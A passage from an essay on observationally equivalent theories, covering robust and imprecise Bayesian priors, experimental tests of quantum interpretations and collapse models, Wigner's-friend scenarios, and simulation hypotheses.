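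The range also measures how much the prior has added. Giacomini and Kitagawa divide the width of the ordinary Bayesian interval by the width of the interval that holds for every unrevisable prior, and subtract the result from 1. The right-hand column of the table uses this formula.

In practice, the range can be wide or narrow. Giacomini and Kitagawa examined a standard model of how a country's output responds to monetary policy. The same statistics fit many accounts of cause and effect, so economists impose restrictions, for instance on the signs of some effects. All of the 90% ranges they report include zero, and with sign restrictions alone, the usual Bayesian results came largely from the part of the prior that data cannot revise. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies the same method to models of the oil market and finds narrow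 ranges, with robust intervals much like the ordinary ones. Readers who saw only the ordinary intervals could not tell the two cases apart.

Giacomini and Kitagawa accept that the ordinary posterior is valid if someone can justify a particular unrevisable prior, and they suggest publishing it alongside the results from many priors. A supporter of shorter theories can therefore still argue for a description-length prior, as long as readers can see what it contributed to the results.

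The method carries over to equivalent theories if φ stands for a complete set of predictions. Theories with the same predictions then share a φ, and the part of the prior that data can't revise determines how they divide its probability. Suppose the data have ruled out everything except many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics. The statement "the wave function always obeys the Schrödinger equation" is true in both, so its probability is 1 however they divide the probability, although nobody observes the wave function directly. "The electron followed a single path" is true in only one, so its probability can be anything from 0 to 1. It is therefore possible to suspend judgement about the path and still accept some claims about what nobody observes.

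### A committee of priors

Philosophers have a broader version of this idea, called imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of one. Each function assigns an exact probability to every statement, and when evidence arrives, the person updates each function separately by Bayes's rule. If every function gives a statement a probability of at least 0.7, then so does the person, but she has no single probability for it if the functions disagree.

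With a committee, the two coins no longer look the same. Every member gives the fair coin a probability of one half of landing heads, while the members' probabilities for the other coin range from 0 to 1. The ice in the cloud is no longer a problem either, because the set of all distributions over times corresponds exactly to the set of all distributions over fall rates.

Bradley, who defends imprecise probability, argues that some versions of it meet three requirements on rational belief better than ordinary probability theory does. One is that a person's beliefs shouldn't depend on irrelevant differences in how someone presents her situation. The choice of description language looks like such a difference. If changing the programming language reverses the ranking of A and B, a committee with a member for each language can at least represent what stays the same.

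### The objection that the range is empty

If we report the full range of probabilities we get by considering every universal machine, we can say almost nothing. For either theory, some machine makes its program shorter than its rival's by as much as we like, so the probability of A ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Even the probability that the Earth is more than a week old has this range, since some machines have a very short program for a creator who made it a few days ago. If "undetermined" applies equally to the age of the Earth and the path of an electron, it is little help to anyone deciding what to think about either.

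Using the priors from every machine prevents learning even where data could settle the question. Suppose a coin lands heads 68% of the time. Theory C, which gives this correct rate, eventually overtakes theory A, which says the coin is fair, on every machine. But after any number of tosses, A is still ahead on some machines because it started with such a large lead. The range of probabilities therefore stays near its original width forever, although the probabilities on each machine gradually shift toward C. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

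The philosopher James M. Joyce, a leading supporter of imprecise probability, accepts that in some cases evidence will not narrow a range of probabilities. He argues that if you really know nothing about a coin's bias, you also know nothing about how a run of heads should change your opinion. Vallinder answers that the problem is far more common than Joyce seems to realise. If the set of priors has to include every prior compatible with having no evidence, the starting range is 0 to 1 for practically every statement that could be true or false, and it stays there for a great many of them.

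Excluding members with extreme opinions doesn't solve this problem. Suppose every member has to start with a probability of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, and 900 of the first 1,000 tosses come up heads. One eligible member started at 0.405, as if she had already seen 4,050 heads in 10,000 tosses. Her probability is now 4,950 out of 11,000, or 0.45. Vallinder proves that for any run of tosses and any probability between the starting limits, some eligible member ends up at that probability.

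Limiting how stubborn members can be would work better. If nobody may start with more than 10,000 imaginary tosses, then after a million real ones every member will be within one percentage point of the observed frequency. But someone has to choose the limit, and the evidence doesn't determine what it should be. Vallinder concludes that supporters of imprecise probability have to let the choice of committee be largely subjective, which removes much of their advantage over Bayesians who choose one prior.

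Giacomini and Kitagawa's method avoids inertia by using a set of priors that all share a single prior for φ and differ only on matters that data can never settle. Data can then favour Theory C over A in the normal way, and only the question of the path stays open. The prior for φ is still a choice that goes beyond the evidence, but its influence fades as data accumulate. This approach seems to me right for coins and surveys. It doesn't help with the age of the Earth, because an ancient Earth and one created last Tuesday have the same φ, so the set still includes every way of dividing the probability between them.

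#### Leaving out the strangest languages

One could instead admit only languages that are close to one another, such as a set in which any two can emulate each other with interpreters of at most 20 bits, which is very short for an interpreter. By the invariance theorem, the log-odds between two theories can still differ by up to 40 bits from one language to another, a factor of 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. If theory A is 20 bits shorter than theory B in one language, it may be 20 bits longer in another, so A's probability could be anywhere from about one in a million to about 999,999 in a million, depending on the language.

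The restriction does help rule out more far-fetched rivals. If the theory that the world was created last Tuesday is 1,000 bits longer than ordinary geology in one of these languages, it is at least 960 bits longer in all of them, which is enough to report that the Earth is old.

A critic will ask why we should consider these languages and not others. A group of bizarre languages can be just as close to one another, so someone has to choose the centre of the group. *Estimation Under Ambiguity*, an economics paper, does something similar when it starts from a benchmark prior and considers the priors near it. Choosing a group of languages is less arbitrary than choosing a single language, because people who disagree about the best language may agree on a group that contains all their favourites. But the group is still a choice, and people who share no favourites would need the kind of argument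 that supporters of shorter theories have been looking for.

### When learning makes the range wider

Another objection is that new information can leave a committee with less definite opinions than it had before. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you know nothing about whether some statement is true, such as that a certain stranger's middle name is Ruth. A friend who knows the answer covers the markings on a fair coin so that you can't tell which side is heads. She writes the true sentence, "It is Ruth" or "It is not Ruth", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She then tosses the coin, and it lands with "It is Ruth" showing.

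Before you look, every member of your committee gives heads a probability of one half. After you look, each member reasons that the coin landed heads if and only if the name is Ruth. A member who gave Ruth a probability of 0.9 now gives heads 0.9, and one who gave it 0.1 now gives heads 0.1. The committee's probabilities for heads were all exactly one half, and now they cover everything between 0 and 1. This widening is called dilation, and it would also have happened if the other sentence had come up.

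White finds this absurd. The sentence seems to have nothing to do with how the coin landed, and if you know your opinion will become vague whatever you see, it is hard to explain why it should be sharp now. There is also a practical worry that a committee might expect to be worse off for looking at free information before it decides, which an ordinary Bayesian never does.

I don't think the example is as damaging as it first appears. Once the coin has landed, "heads" and "Ruth" are the same question, so someone with no opinion about the name can't have a sharp one about the coin. Each member also reasoned perfectly well on her own. The two vague states differ too, since a member who is confident of heads after seeing one sentence would be confident of tails after seeing the other. Eva and Stern add, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, that a much broader class of theories than imprecise probability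 counts it as rational to lose opinions on learning something.

White's trick also needs a friend who knows the answer, and nobody knows the path of the electron. For equivalent theories, the range is more likely to widen for a more ordinary reason. Suppose many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics together have a probability of one half, and a third theory, which makes different predictions and has no particle paths, has the other half. The probability that the electron has a single path is then between 0 and 1/2, depending on how the first two theories divide their share. If an experiment refutes the third theory, the range becomes 0 to 1. It widens even though the physicist has learned something important, namely that the only theories left are ones no experiment can separate.

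### Deciding when the committee disagrees

A wide range of probabilities may also leave people unsure what to do, because some of the probabilities favor acting and others don't. The philosopher Adam Elga argued that this leads to plainly bad choices. Suppose you know nothing about a coin's bias, and someone offers you two bets, one after the other. The first loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails. The second wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. Each has an expected value anywhere from −$10 to $15, so it seems permissible to refuse either one. But anyone who refuses both passes up a certain $5.

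Elga concluded that no decision rule for committees could forbid a person from refusing both bets, but later acknowledged in an erratum that some can. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele point out that those rules have odd consequences in other cases, and they are willing to allow a person to refuse both bets. One can also treat Elga's case as a problem about decisions and keep the committee as an account of belief. People often can't compare two careers, and it would be strange to conclude that they must secretly have ranked them.

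Economists have to recommend an action, so they need a rule for choosing one. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) considers a rule based on regret, which is how much worse an action turns out than the best action would have. Under this rule, economists choose the action with the smallest average worst-case regret, where the worst case is taken over all the priors that data cannot revise and the average is taken over the things that data can revise.

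Suppose stunning each fish costs a fishing crew 1 unit and prevents 20 units of suffering if fish feel pain. If they don't, a crew that stuns them wastes 1 unit. If they do, a crew that doesn't stun them causes 20 units of suffering to save 1, so its regret is 19. Because stunning has a much smaller worst-case regret, the crew can choose it even if the probability of pain could be anything from 0 to 1. An ordinary Bayesian would also choose it if she gave pain a probability above 5%.

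But if every equivalent theory is allowed, this rule's verdict can always be reversed. On another theory, fish behave in exactly the same way but stunning causes them 1,000 units of undetectable agony, so the worst case is now worse for the crew that stuns. On a third, failing to stun is ten times as bad as that, and so on without end. The economists avoid this because their models restrict what may happen. A crew would have to restrict the theories as well, and since no observation favours one over another, its reason for leaving some out would have to come from a prior. I think this is a more serious problem for the view than dilation or Elga's bets.

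### Naming the priors

A more modest proposal is to report the answer under each of several named priors, along with the full range. A physicist could write that A has a probability of 99.9% in language 1 and 0.4% in language 2, and that no experiment will change either number. A reader who prefers language 1 can then use the first number, and a reader with no preference can see that the data won't determine which to use. According to *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017), Moon and Schorfheide similarly advise Bayesians to publish the estimated identified set next to the posterior.

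Whoever writes the report can still mislead readers by choosing which priors to name. If the report lists five languages that favour A and one that favours B, many readers will treat the count as support for A. Reporting the full range of probabilities gives some protection, but for equivalent theories that range usually runs from 0 to 1, so it can't distinguish a fairly close question from one as settled as the age of the Earth.

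Statisticians can convey that difference without choosing a cut-off by working out how far an assumption would have to change before a conclusion failed. If 60% of the city's respondents had wanted the tram instead of half, a majority of the whole city would want it as long as more than 35% of the silent residents did. Readers can judge whether 35% is likely. Similarly, a physicist could report that A leads B by 10 bits in language 1, so a change of language would reverse the ranking if it moved the log-odds by more than 10 bits towards B. A geologist could report that the ancient Earth leads last Tuesday's creation by 1,000 bits. Neither lead comes from data, but the geologist's readers would have much less reason to worry that a change of language would reverse the ranking. The numbers still depend on the language used to measure them, but readers know which language that was and how large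 a change would reverse the ranking.

Supporters of shorter theories could accept a report like this and then argue for language 1. Verificationists would object that it treats a difference in wording as an open question. They are sometimes right. For example, nobody should report that it is undetermined which of two bell curves is number 1, because the numbers are only labels. Before a statistician reports a question as undetermined, she has to decide that there is something to determine, which she can't do from the width of the range.

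## Whether the interpretations of quantum mechanics really predict the same

A physicist who wants to report a question as undetermined also has to check that no experiment could settle it. Only some of the "interpretations" of quantum mechanics make the same predictions, though people often talk as if they all did. Others predict effects that physicists have already looked for and failed to find.

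Many-worlds, Bohmian mechanics and textbook quantum mechanics give the same probabilities for ordinary experiments, such as sending electrons through two slits. For Bohmian mechanics, this agreement depends on quantum equilibrium, the condition that the particles' positions follow the Born rule. The physicist Antony Valentini has suggested that particles were not in quantum equilibrium in the very early universe. That version of the theory predicts departures from standard quantum mechanics, so it isn't observationally equivalent to many-worlds.

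Spontaneous-collapse theories change the Schrödinger equation. In 1986, GianCarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber proposed the GRW theory, in which every particle collapses at random times to a region about 10⁻⁷ metres wide. They suggested a rate of about 10⁻¹⁶ per second, or once every 300 million years on average for a single particle. But a one-gram pointer contains about 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, and one of them will typically collapse within about 20 nanoseconds. If the pointer is in two places at once, the collapse of one particle gives the whole pointer a definite place. This explains why electrons can interfere with themselves while nobody sees a pointer in two places. A later version, continuous spontaneous localization (CSL), replaces the sudden jumps with continuous random noise.

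### Looking for radiation from collapse

In collapse theories, the noise that gives particles definite positions also jostles them, which makes charged particles emit radiation. Ordinary quantum mechanics predicts no such radiation. Physicists can therefore test collapse theories by monitoring a piece of matter, in a place with very little background radiation, for X-rays and gamma rays that nothing else explains.

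One theory they have tested this way connects collapse with gravity. Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose independently argued that if a stone is in two places at once, its gravitational field has two shapes at once, and that this can last only for a time of about

τ = ħ / E

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is an energy that grows with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. If particles were points, E would be infinite and every superposition would collapse instantly, so the theory has to spread each particle's mass over some distance R₀. A smaller R₀ means faster collapse and more radiation. One can treat R₀ as an unknown constant, or follow Penrose and use the distance over which the nuclei in the material are actually spread. In a cold germanium crystal this is about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres, which leaves the theory with no adjustable number.

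Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, reported a search at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead stops nearly all cosmic rays. Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?*, describe its design. The team put a germanium detector inside copper and lead shielding, collected data for about 62 days, and simulated the radioactivity they already knew about. For this apparatus, collapse should add a number of events equal to

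1.8 × 10⁻²⁹ m³ / R₀³

With Penrose's value of R₀, collapse would produce about 144,000 events. The team counted 576, compared with 506 in the simulation, and did not consider the extra 70 convincing evidence of collapse. They concluded, with 95% probability, that R₀ is more than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, about eleven times Penrose's value.

Assuming simple counting statistics, this result shifts the log-odds between the version with Penrose's value and no collapse by about 200,000 bits. A difference of 10 or even 1,000 bits in description length is negligible by comparison.

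Curceanu and colleagues, who include members of the original team, point out that the experiment didn't test Penrose's proposal, despite later claims that it ruled out gravity-related collapse altogether. The predicted radiation follows from Diósi's equation for the collapse noise. Penrose proposed a lifetime for superpositions but no equation for how they collapse, so his proposal alone predicts no radiation. A direct test of Penrose's proposal would require putting something like a small mirror in two places at once and timing how long the superposition lasts, which is still too difficult.

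Later searches raised the limit on R₀. In *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2025) used a dark matter detector containing several tonnes of liquid xenon, also at Gran Sasso. At the lower energies they studied, the radiation from an atom's electrons partly cancels the radiation from its protons, and their search was the first to account for this. The table uses the figures that Curceanu and colleagues converted to a common convention.

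| Search | Data | R₀ must exceed (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Sasso, 2021 | Germanium, about 62 days | 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ m |
| Majorana Demonstrator, 2022 | Germanium, 37.5 kilogram-years | 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m |
| XENONnT | Xenon, 1.16 tonne-years | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ m |

If XENONnT's limit is right, collapse of this kind can account for at most about 0.2 events in the 2021 team's count, so the team's 70 extra events had some other source.

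For CSL, XENONnT's result excludes the values that Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber suggested for the collapse rate and the collapse width. The amount of radiation depends on the rate divided by the square of the width. Aprile and colleagues found that this ratio is below 0.0037 per second per square metre, whereas the suggested values give 0.01. They put the disagreement at 9.1 standard deviations and report that no earlier experiment had excluded those values.

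Supporters of collapse can choose a lower rate or a larger R₀ only within limits, because collapse must still happen fast enough to explain what people see. A common requirement is that an object just big enough to see must collapse within about a hundredth of a second, roughly the shortest time the eye can distinguish. For an object about 10 micrometres across, Aprile and colleagues quote an upper limit on R₀ of about 10⁻⁷ metres. The remaining values therefore cover a factor of roughly 200, and future detectors could shrink that range.

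Another way to escape the limits is to change the noise. The radiation searches assume white noise, which is equally strong at all frequencies. An X-ray of 1,000 electronvolts oscillates about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ times per second, and noise without such fast fluctuations wouldn't produce it. Limits from experiments on slow mechanical motion are much harder to escape this way, according to *Testing Spontaneous Collapse Models with Coulomb Mediated Squeezing* (2026). The best-known data of this kind come from LISA Pathfinder, a spacecraft that kept two metal cubes in almost perfect free fall. *Improved bounds on collapse models from rotational noise of LISA Pathfinder* (Altamura, Vinante and Carlesso, 2025) used fluctuations in the cubes' angles to set a tighter limit on CSL than earlier work had found from their motion in a line.

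### Undoing an observation

Textbook quantum mechanics also has a rule that the wave function collapses when someone makes a measurement, but textbooks rarely define measurement. In ordinary experiments, it makes no practical difference whether the collapse happens at the detector, in the physicist's brain or not at all. In 1985, David Deutsch proposed an experiment in which it would make a difference.

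Deutsch's experiment needs an observer every particle of whom someone else can control, such as an artificial intelligence running on a quantum computer. This observer, called the friend, receives an electron whose spin points right, which in quantum mechanics is an equal superposition of up and down, and measures whether it is up or down. She then sends out a note saying that she has seen one definite result, without revealing which. The experimenter outside then runs her measurement backwards, which erases her memory of the result, and checks whether the spin points right or left.

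If her observation caused no collapse, the reversal restores the original state and the spin always points right. If it did cause a collapse, the spin was up or down before the reversal, and it will point right only half the time. Each "right" doubles the odds that there was no collapse. Twenty in a row would multiply those odds by about a million, and with perfect equipment a single "left" would rule out the no-collapse hypothesis.

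Many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics both predict "right" every time, because in both the wave function always obeys the Schrödinger equation. They also both predict the note. In Bohmian mechanics the friend saw one result, and in many-worlds there were two friends, each of whom saw one. The experiment could therefore refute both theories, but it couldn't favour one over the other. It would also produce a new latent statement, "the friend saw up", which nobody could check afterwards because any record of her result would have spoiled the reversal.

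The experiment might not refute GRW or the Diósi-Penrose theory either. In those theories, collapse depends on how much the arrangement of mass differs between the two branches of the superposition, whether or not anyone is thinking. If a quantum computer's states for "up" and "down" have nearly the same arrangement of mass, the friend could observe a result without triggering a collapse.

#### Two friends

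Physicists call Deutsch's setting a Wigner's-friend experiment, after Eugene Wigner, who in 1961 imagined a friend making a measurement in a sealed laboratory. *A strong no-go theorem on the Wigner's friend paradox* (2019) uses a version with two friends, who each measure one particle of an entangled pair. An experimenter outside each laboratory can control everything in it, and chooses at random whether to ask the friend what she saw or to undo her measurement and measure something else.

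The theorem assumes that the experimenters' choices are not correlated in advance with what they are measuring, that a choice made in one laboratory doesn't influence results in the other, and that whatever a friend observes is an absolute fact, not just a fact relative to her or to her world. Together these assumptions limit how strongly the results can be correlated. Quantum mechanics predicts stronger correlations than they allow if experimenters can control a friend in this way.

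John Bell proved a similar theorem in 1964, and experiments have shown that at least one of his assumptions is false. The new assumptions, together called Local Friendliness, are weaker. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) explains that when each experimenter has three measurements to choose from, Local Friendliness allows some correlations that Bell's assumptions forbid. A violation of Local Friendliness would therefore rule out more theories than a violation of Bell's limits does.

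It would still not favour many-worlds over Bohmian mechanics, because supporters of both expect the same violation, though for different reasons. Those who support many-worlds deny that a friend's result is absolute, since another result occurs in another world. Supporters of Bohmian mechanics say that distant choices can have an influence, since the guiding equation lets one particle's motion depend on where all the others are.

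Experimenters have carried out small versions of the Wigner's friend experiment in which a single photon plays the friend. *Wigner's friend's memory and the no-signaling principle* (2023) reports that they confirmed the correlations quantum mechanics predicts. But anyone who wants to keep Local Friendliness can say that a photon doesn't observe anything.

Howard Wiseman, Eric Cavalcanti and Eleanor Rieffel answered this with a "thoughtful" version of the theorem, in which the friend is a human-level AI on a quantum computer. *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) sets out the theorem's assumptions. A person assumes that her own communicable thoughts are absolutely real, and that if someone else shows cognitive ability at least equal to hers, the thoughts they communicate are just as real. Together with similar assumptions about locality and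 where thoughts take place, these assumptions contradict quantum mechanics if people can build both human-level AI and a very large, fast quantum computer.

*Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* calls it debatable whether such an AI would be a genuine observer. The experiment is also far from feasible. *Assessing and Advancing the Potential of Quantum Computing* (2024), a NASA study, says the two sides would have to be at least as far apart as the Earth and the Moon. Light takes about 1.3 seconds to cover that distance, so the friend would have that long to think before a signal from the other side could reach her. AI has made great progress since the proposal, but quantum computers still lag far behind what the experiment needs, according to *Extended Wigner's Friend Scenarios with Agent-like Observers on Quantum Computers* (2026).

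### The speed of tunnelling photons

In July 2025, *Nature* published an experiment that seemed to distinguish Bohmian mechanics from standard quantum mechanics, which the general theorems rule out. In *Energy–speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics* (Sharoglazova, Puplauskis and colleagues, 2025), the experimenters measured how fast particles move in a region that they don't have enough energy to enter under classical physics. They concluded that the Bohmian guiding equation gives the wrong answer.

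They used photons trapped between two mirrors, which behave like particles with a very small mass m. The photons travel along a channel until they meet a step in energy that is too high for them. Their wave function doesn't stop at the step but fades away inside it. A second channel starts at the step and runs alongside the first, and photons hop between the two at a known rate J. If all the photons start in the first channel, the share in the second should grow as the square of J times the elapsed time. At a distance x beyond the step, a particle with speed v has been travelling for a time x/v, so the share should be

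(Jx / v)²

A camera shows how bright each channel is at each distance, and from this the experimenters calculated v. They found that it depends on how far the particles' energy falls short, written |Δ|:

v = √(2|Δ| / m)

The speed is about 2,100 kilometres per second when the shortfall is 0.1 thousandths of an electronvolt, and it doubles when the shortfall is four times as large. Particles with less energy therefore seem to move faster inside the step. In the guiding equation, velocity depends on how the phase of the wave function changes from place to place. The experimenters measured this too and found an average of 59 kilometres per second, with an uncertainty of 42. They argued that the particles are practically standing still on the Bohmian account.

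In *Comment on "Energy-speed relationship of quantum particles challenges Bohmian mechanics"* (2025), Drezet, Lazarovici and Nabet deny that the experiment challenges Bohmian mechanics. They point out that the camera records only where the photons are, and that Bohmian mechanics and standard quantum mechanics predict the same brightness at every point. Anything calculated from the brightness, including v, will therefore also be the same in both theories. They estimate that the light leaking through the mirrors gives the Bohmian particles a speed of about 30 kilometres per second, which fits the phase measurement.

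*Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region* (Beck, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) argues that v comes out so large because the hopping between channels no longer measures time inside the step. Across the two channels, the wave function is a sum of a symmetric and an antisymmetric pattern. If the particles have enough energy, both patterns travel, and the photons swing back and forth between the channels. Otherwise, both patterns fade with distance, one slightly faster than the other. This changes the proportions of the mixture with depth, so the second channel's share grows, but the growth doesn't show how long a particle took to get there. The fading is the same in standard quantum mechanics, so the argument doesn't depend on Bohmian mechanics.

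The experimenters have not withdrawn their claim. In *Reaffirming a Challenge to Bohmian Mechanics*, a reply since updated to answer Beck and colleagues, Klaers, Sharoglazova and Puplauskis (2025) grant that Bohmian mechanics predicts the measured brightness and say they dispute only the guiding equation. They note that, close to the step, the share grows by the same law whether or not the particles have enough energy, and that the hopping rate affects the calculated speed in the same way in both cases. They therefore see no reason to trust the clock in one case and reject it in the other.

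That symmetry is some reason to call v a speed, but it doesn't show that anything travelled at v. In De Haro's account, the empirical content of textbook quantum mechanics consists of measurement results and their probabilities, so it doesn't include a particle's speed between measurements.

Klaers and colleagues also describe a different Bohmian-style theory of the step, in which some particles enter at speed v, turn round at a random depth and come back out at the same speed. The densities of the ingoing and outgoing particles add up to exactly the standard density. The photons hardly move in one theory and move at thousands of kilometres per second in the other, but the camera would record the same picture under both. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the picture can't favour either theory. Someone who finds v a natural measure of speed may think paths that match it more plausible,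 but that preference belongs in the prior.

### What a survey of physicists can show

The same summer, *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 physicists and reported in its headline that they "disagree wildly" about what quantum mechanics implies about reality. About 36% favoured the Copenhagen interpretation, the family of views closest to the textbooks, while about 15% chose many-worlds and 7% Bohmian mechanics. Only about a quarter thought their favourite was correct, and the others considered it adequate or useful.

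These figures are good evidence that the question is open among experts, but they can't be evidence for many-worlds over Bohmian mechanics. Survey answers are observations, so the two theories assign the same probability to every possible survey result. Even if 90% of physicists had chosen many-worlds, its odds against Bohmian mechanics would not change. A survey could provide some evidence for or against collapse theories, because physicists may know about experiments that the reader doesn't.

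### Laudan and Leplin's objection

The history of GRW supports Laudan and Leplin's point that theories can be judged equivalent only relative to the instruments and background assumptions of the time. In 1986, no detector was quiet enough to distinguish GRW with its original parameter values from ordinary quantum mechanics. XENONnT has now excluded those values, but only on the assumption that the collapse noise is white, so a change of background assumptions can also rescue a theory that seemed refuted.

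Bayesians can also accept their other argument, that one of two equivalent theories can gain support through a wider theory, and some numbers show why. Suppose A and B have the same observable consequences and start with equal probabilities, but only A follows from a wider theory W. If A is true, W has a probability of one half, and if B is true, W is false. Let *e* be an observation on some quite different subject, with a probability of 0.9 if W is true and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of *e* is then

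- given A: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5
- given B: 0.1

Observing *e* makes A five times as probable as B. But each theory by itself implies the same observations, while the two give *e* different probabilities, so their likelihoods were never equal and they were not observationally equivalent in the full sense. Laudan and Leplin's argument is therefore an objection to the claim that particular theories have equal likelihoods, not to the claim that equal likelihoods leave the odds unchanged.

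One can also try to restore the equivalence by inventing a theory W′, which makes all of W's predictions but contains B instead of A. Observing *e* then does not change the odds between W and W′. If W′ is as probable given B as W is given A, the odds between A and B also stay even. If W′ is so contrived that it has only a 1% probability given B, *e* still favours A by about 4.6 to 1. The support *e* gives A then depends on a prior judgement that W′ is contrived, the kind of judgement supporters of shorter theories make when they count lines of code.

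### The pairs that remain

| Rival to many-worlds | What could separate them | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GRW and CSL with white noise | Radiation, small random motions | Original values excluded, others open |
| Penrose's lifetime rule without Diósi's equation | Timing a massive superposition | Untested |
| Collapse whenever someone observes | Deutsch's experiment | Beyond present technology |
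| Bohmian mechanics out of equilibrium | Departures from the Born rule | No confirmed departure |
| Bohmian mechanics in equilibrium | No known experiment | Equivalent, at least for slow particles |

Physicists have used Bohmian mechanics widely to model matter at low speeds, where it reproduces the standard predictions. At high energies, particles appear and disappear, and *A Simple Understanding of Quantum Electrodynamics Using Bohmian Trajectories* notes that critics often consider this incompatible with particles that follow definite paths. Bohmians have proposed several extensions to account for it. If one of them works, the equivalence between Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds would extend to data from particle accelerators, but if none does, those data would be ordinary evidence against Bohmian mechanics.

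Bohmian mechanics in equilibrium also has equivalent alternatives. Its guiding equation makes particles follow the flow of probability, but one can add to that flow any circulation that brings as much probability into each region as it takes out. The particles then follow different paths, while the probability density stays the same at every point and time. Klaers and colleagues note that the number of such theories is unlimited. Someone who gives Bohmian mechanics a probability of one half because she thinks electrons have definite paths must still divide that half among theories that assign them different paths, and measuring where the electrons arrive will not help her do so.

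## Simulation hypotheses and the counting of observers

According to a simulation hypothesis, the world we see is a program running on a computer in some larger world. If the program takes shortcuts, people inside it can look for the resulting flaws and might find them. If it reproduces every observation exactly, the simulated world is observationally equivalent to an unsimulated one, and the odds between them stay at their prior value.

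Rival theories of the electron, such as many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, can't both be true, but an original world and a million simulations of it could all exist. Anyone who thinks so has to ask which of these worlds she is in, and she might set the odds by counting the people in each rather than by comparing the lengths of theories.

### Looking for a grid

Physicists who study quarks already simulate pieces of the universe a few times wider than a proton. They replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012) asked what people would notice if our whole universe ran on such a grid. They assumed that the grid is cubic and that the simulators, like physicists today, started with the method that needs the least computation.

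A grid limits how much energy a particle can have, because the particle's wavelength can't be shorter than about two grid steps. From the highest cosmic-ray energies, Beane and colleagues calculated that neighbouring grid points can be at most about 2 × 10⁻²⁷ metres apart, roughly a trillionth of the width of a proton. They also derived a weaker limit from the magnetism of the muon, a heavier relative of the electron.

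A cubic grid also has special directions. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of possible signs of other civilisations, explains how this could be observed. Protons with more than about 5 × 10¹⁹ electronvolts should lose energy by colliding with light left over from the early universe, which should produce a cutoff near that energy. On a grid, the cutoff would vary with a proton's direction relative to the grid's axes.

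Such a pattern would be strong evidence for a grid but much weaker evidence for a simulation, since physicists have suggested that space might consist of linked points without anybody simulating it. A simulated grid and an unsimulated grid with the same spacing predict the same pattern, so finding it would not change their relative odds. Failing to find it would rule out only coarse grids. Simulators could use a finer grid or add physicists' standard corrections for hiding a grid's effects.

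Flaws are also easy to find after the fact. Beane and colleagues remark that the cosmological constant, which accelerates the universe's expansion, might be a rounding error by someone who meant to enter zero. They add that nobody can test this at present.

### Arguments that no simulation could work

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that our universe can't be a simulation of any kind. They treat a complete theory of physics as a finite list of axioms with rules for calculating their consequences. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent theory of this sort that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They think some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact state of a black hole. They conclude that nature must contain something that no algorithm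 captures and that a simulation would therefore leave out.

They also cite proofs about ordinary matter, such as the proof that no algorithm can determine, for every system of many particles, whether it will reach thermal equilibrium.

Redden (2025) replies in *Provability vs. Execution* that incompleteness limits what we can prove about a system, but not what the system can do. Redden uses Conway's Game of Life as an analogy. In the game, cells on a grid switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. No algorithm can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out, but any laptop can run the game because it only has to calculate the next step. Redden accepts that the argument would succeed if the laws of nature required something no computer can do, but nobody has shown that they do.

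The reply seems right, and even uncomputable laws wouldn't rule out a simulation that matches everything people observe. Their observations up to any date form a finite record, and for every finite record there is a program that prints it. The program might be very long, but that would make it less probable only under a prior that penalises length.

Another argument is that a simulation would need too much computing power, and therefore too much energy. In *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is obviously infeasible without radically new physics. But he thinks simulators would only need to include what people might notice. They could leave out the inside of the Earth, use rough versions of distant stars, and fill in the view through an electron microscope when someone looks.

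Most of the computation would then go into simulating brains. Bostrom estimates that the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, using technology already worked out in theory, could perform 10⁴² operations per second and so run the whole history in about a millionth of a second. An energy argument can still rule out more detailed simulations, but only if the simulators' universe has the same physics as ours.

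Shortcuts in a simulation could cause mistakes that reveal it to the people inside. Bostrom argues that the simulators could edit the brain of anyone who noticed an anomaly, or go back a few seconds and run that part again. Everyone's memories and records would then be just like those in an unsimulated world.

### Counting simulated people

Bostrom's main argument concerns how many such simulations there are. An ancestor-simulation is a simulation of the people who lived before a civilisation became technologically mature. Let f_P be the fraction of civilisations like ours that reach maturity, f_I the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and N the average number that an interested civilisation runs. The fraction of people with experiences like ours who are simulated is then

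f_sim = f_P × f_I × N / ( f_P × f_I × N + 1 )

Suppose that only 1% of civilisations reach maturity and only 1% of those are interested in running simulations, but that each interested civilisation runs a million. Then there are 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one, and f_sim is about 99%. If each interested civilisation ran only 100 simulations, f_sim would be about 1%.

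The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations had, on average, as many people in their early history as other civilisations did. If they had only a tenth as many, the ratio in the example would fall from 100:1 to about 10:1.

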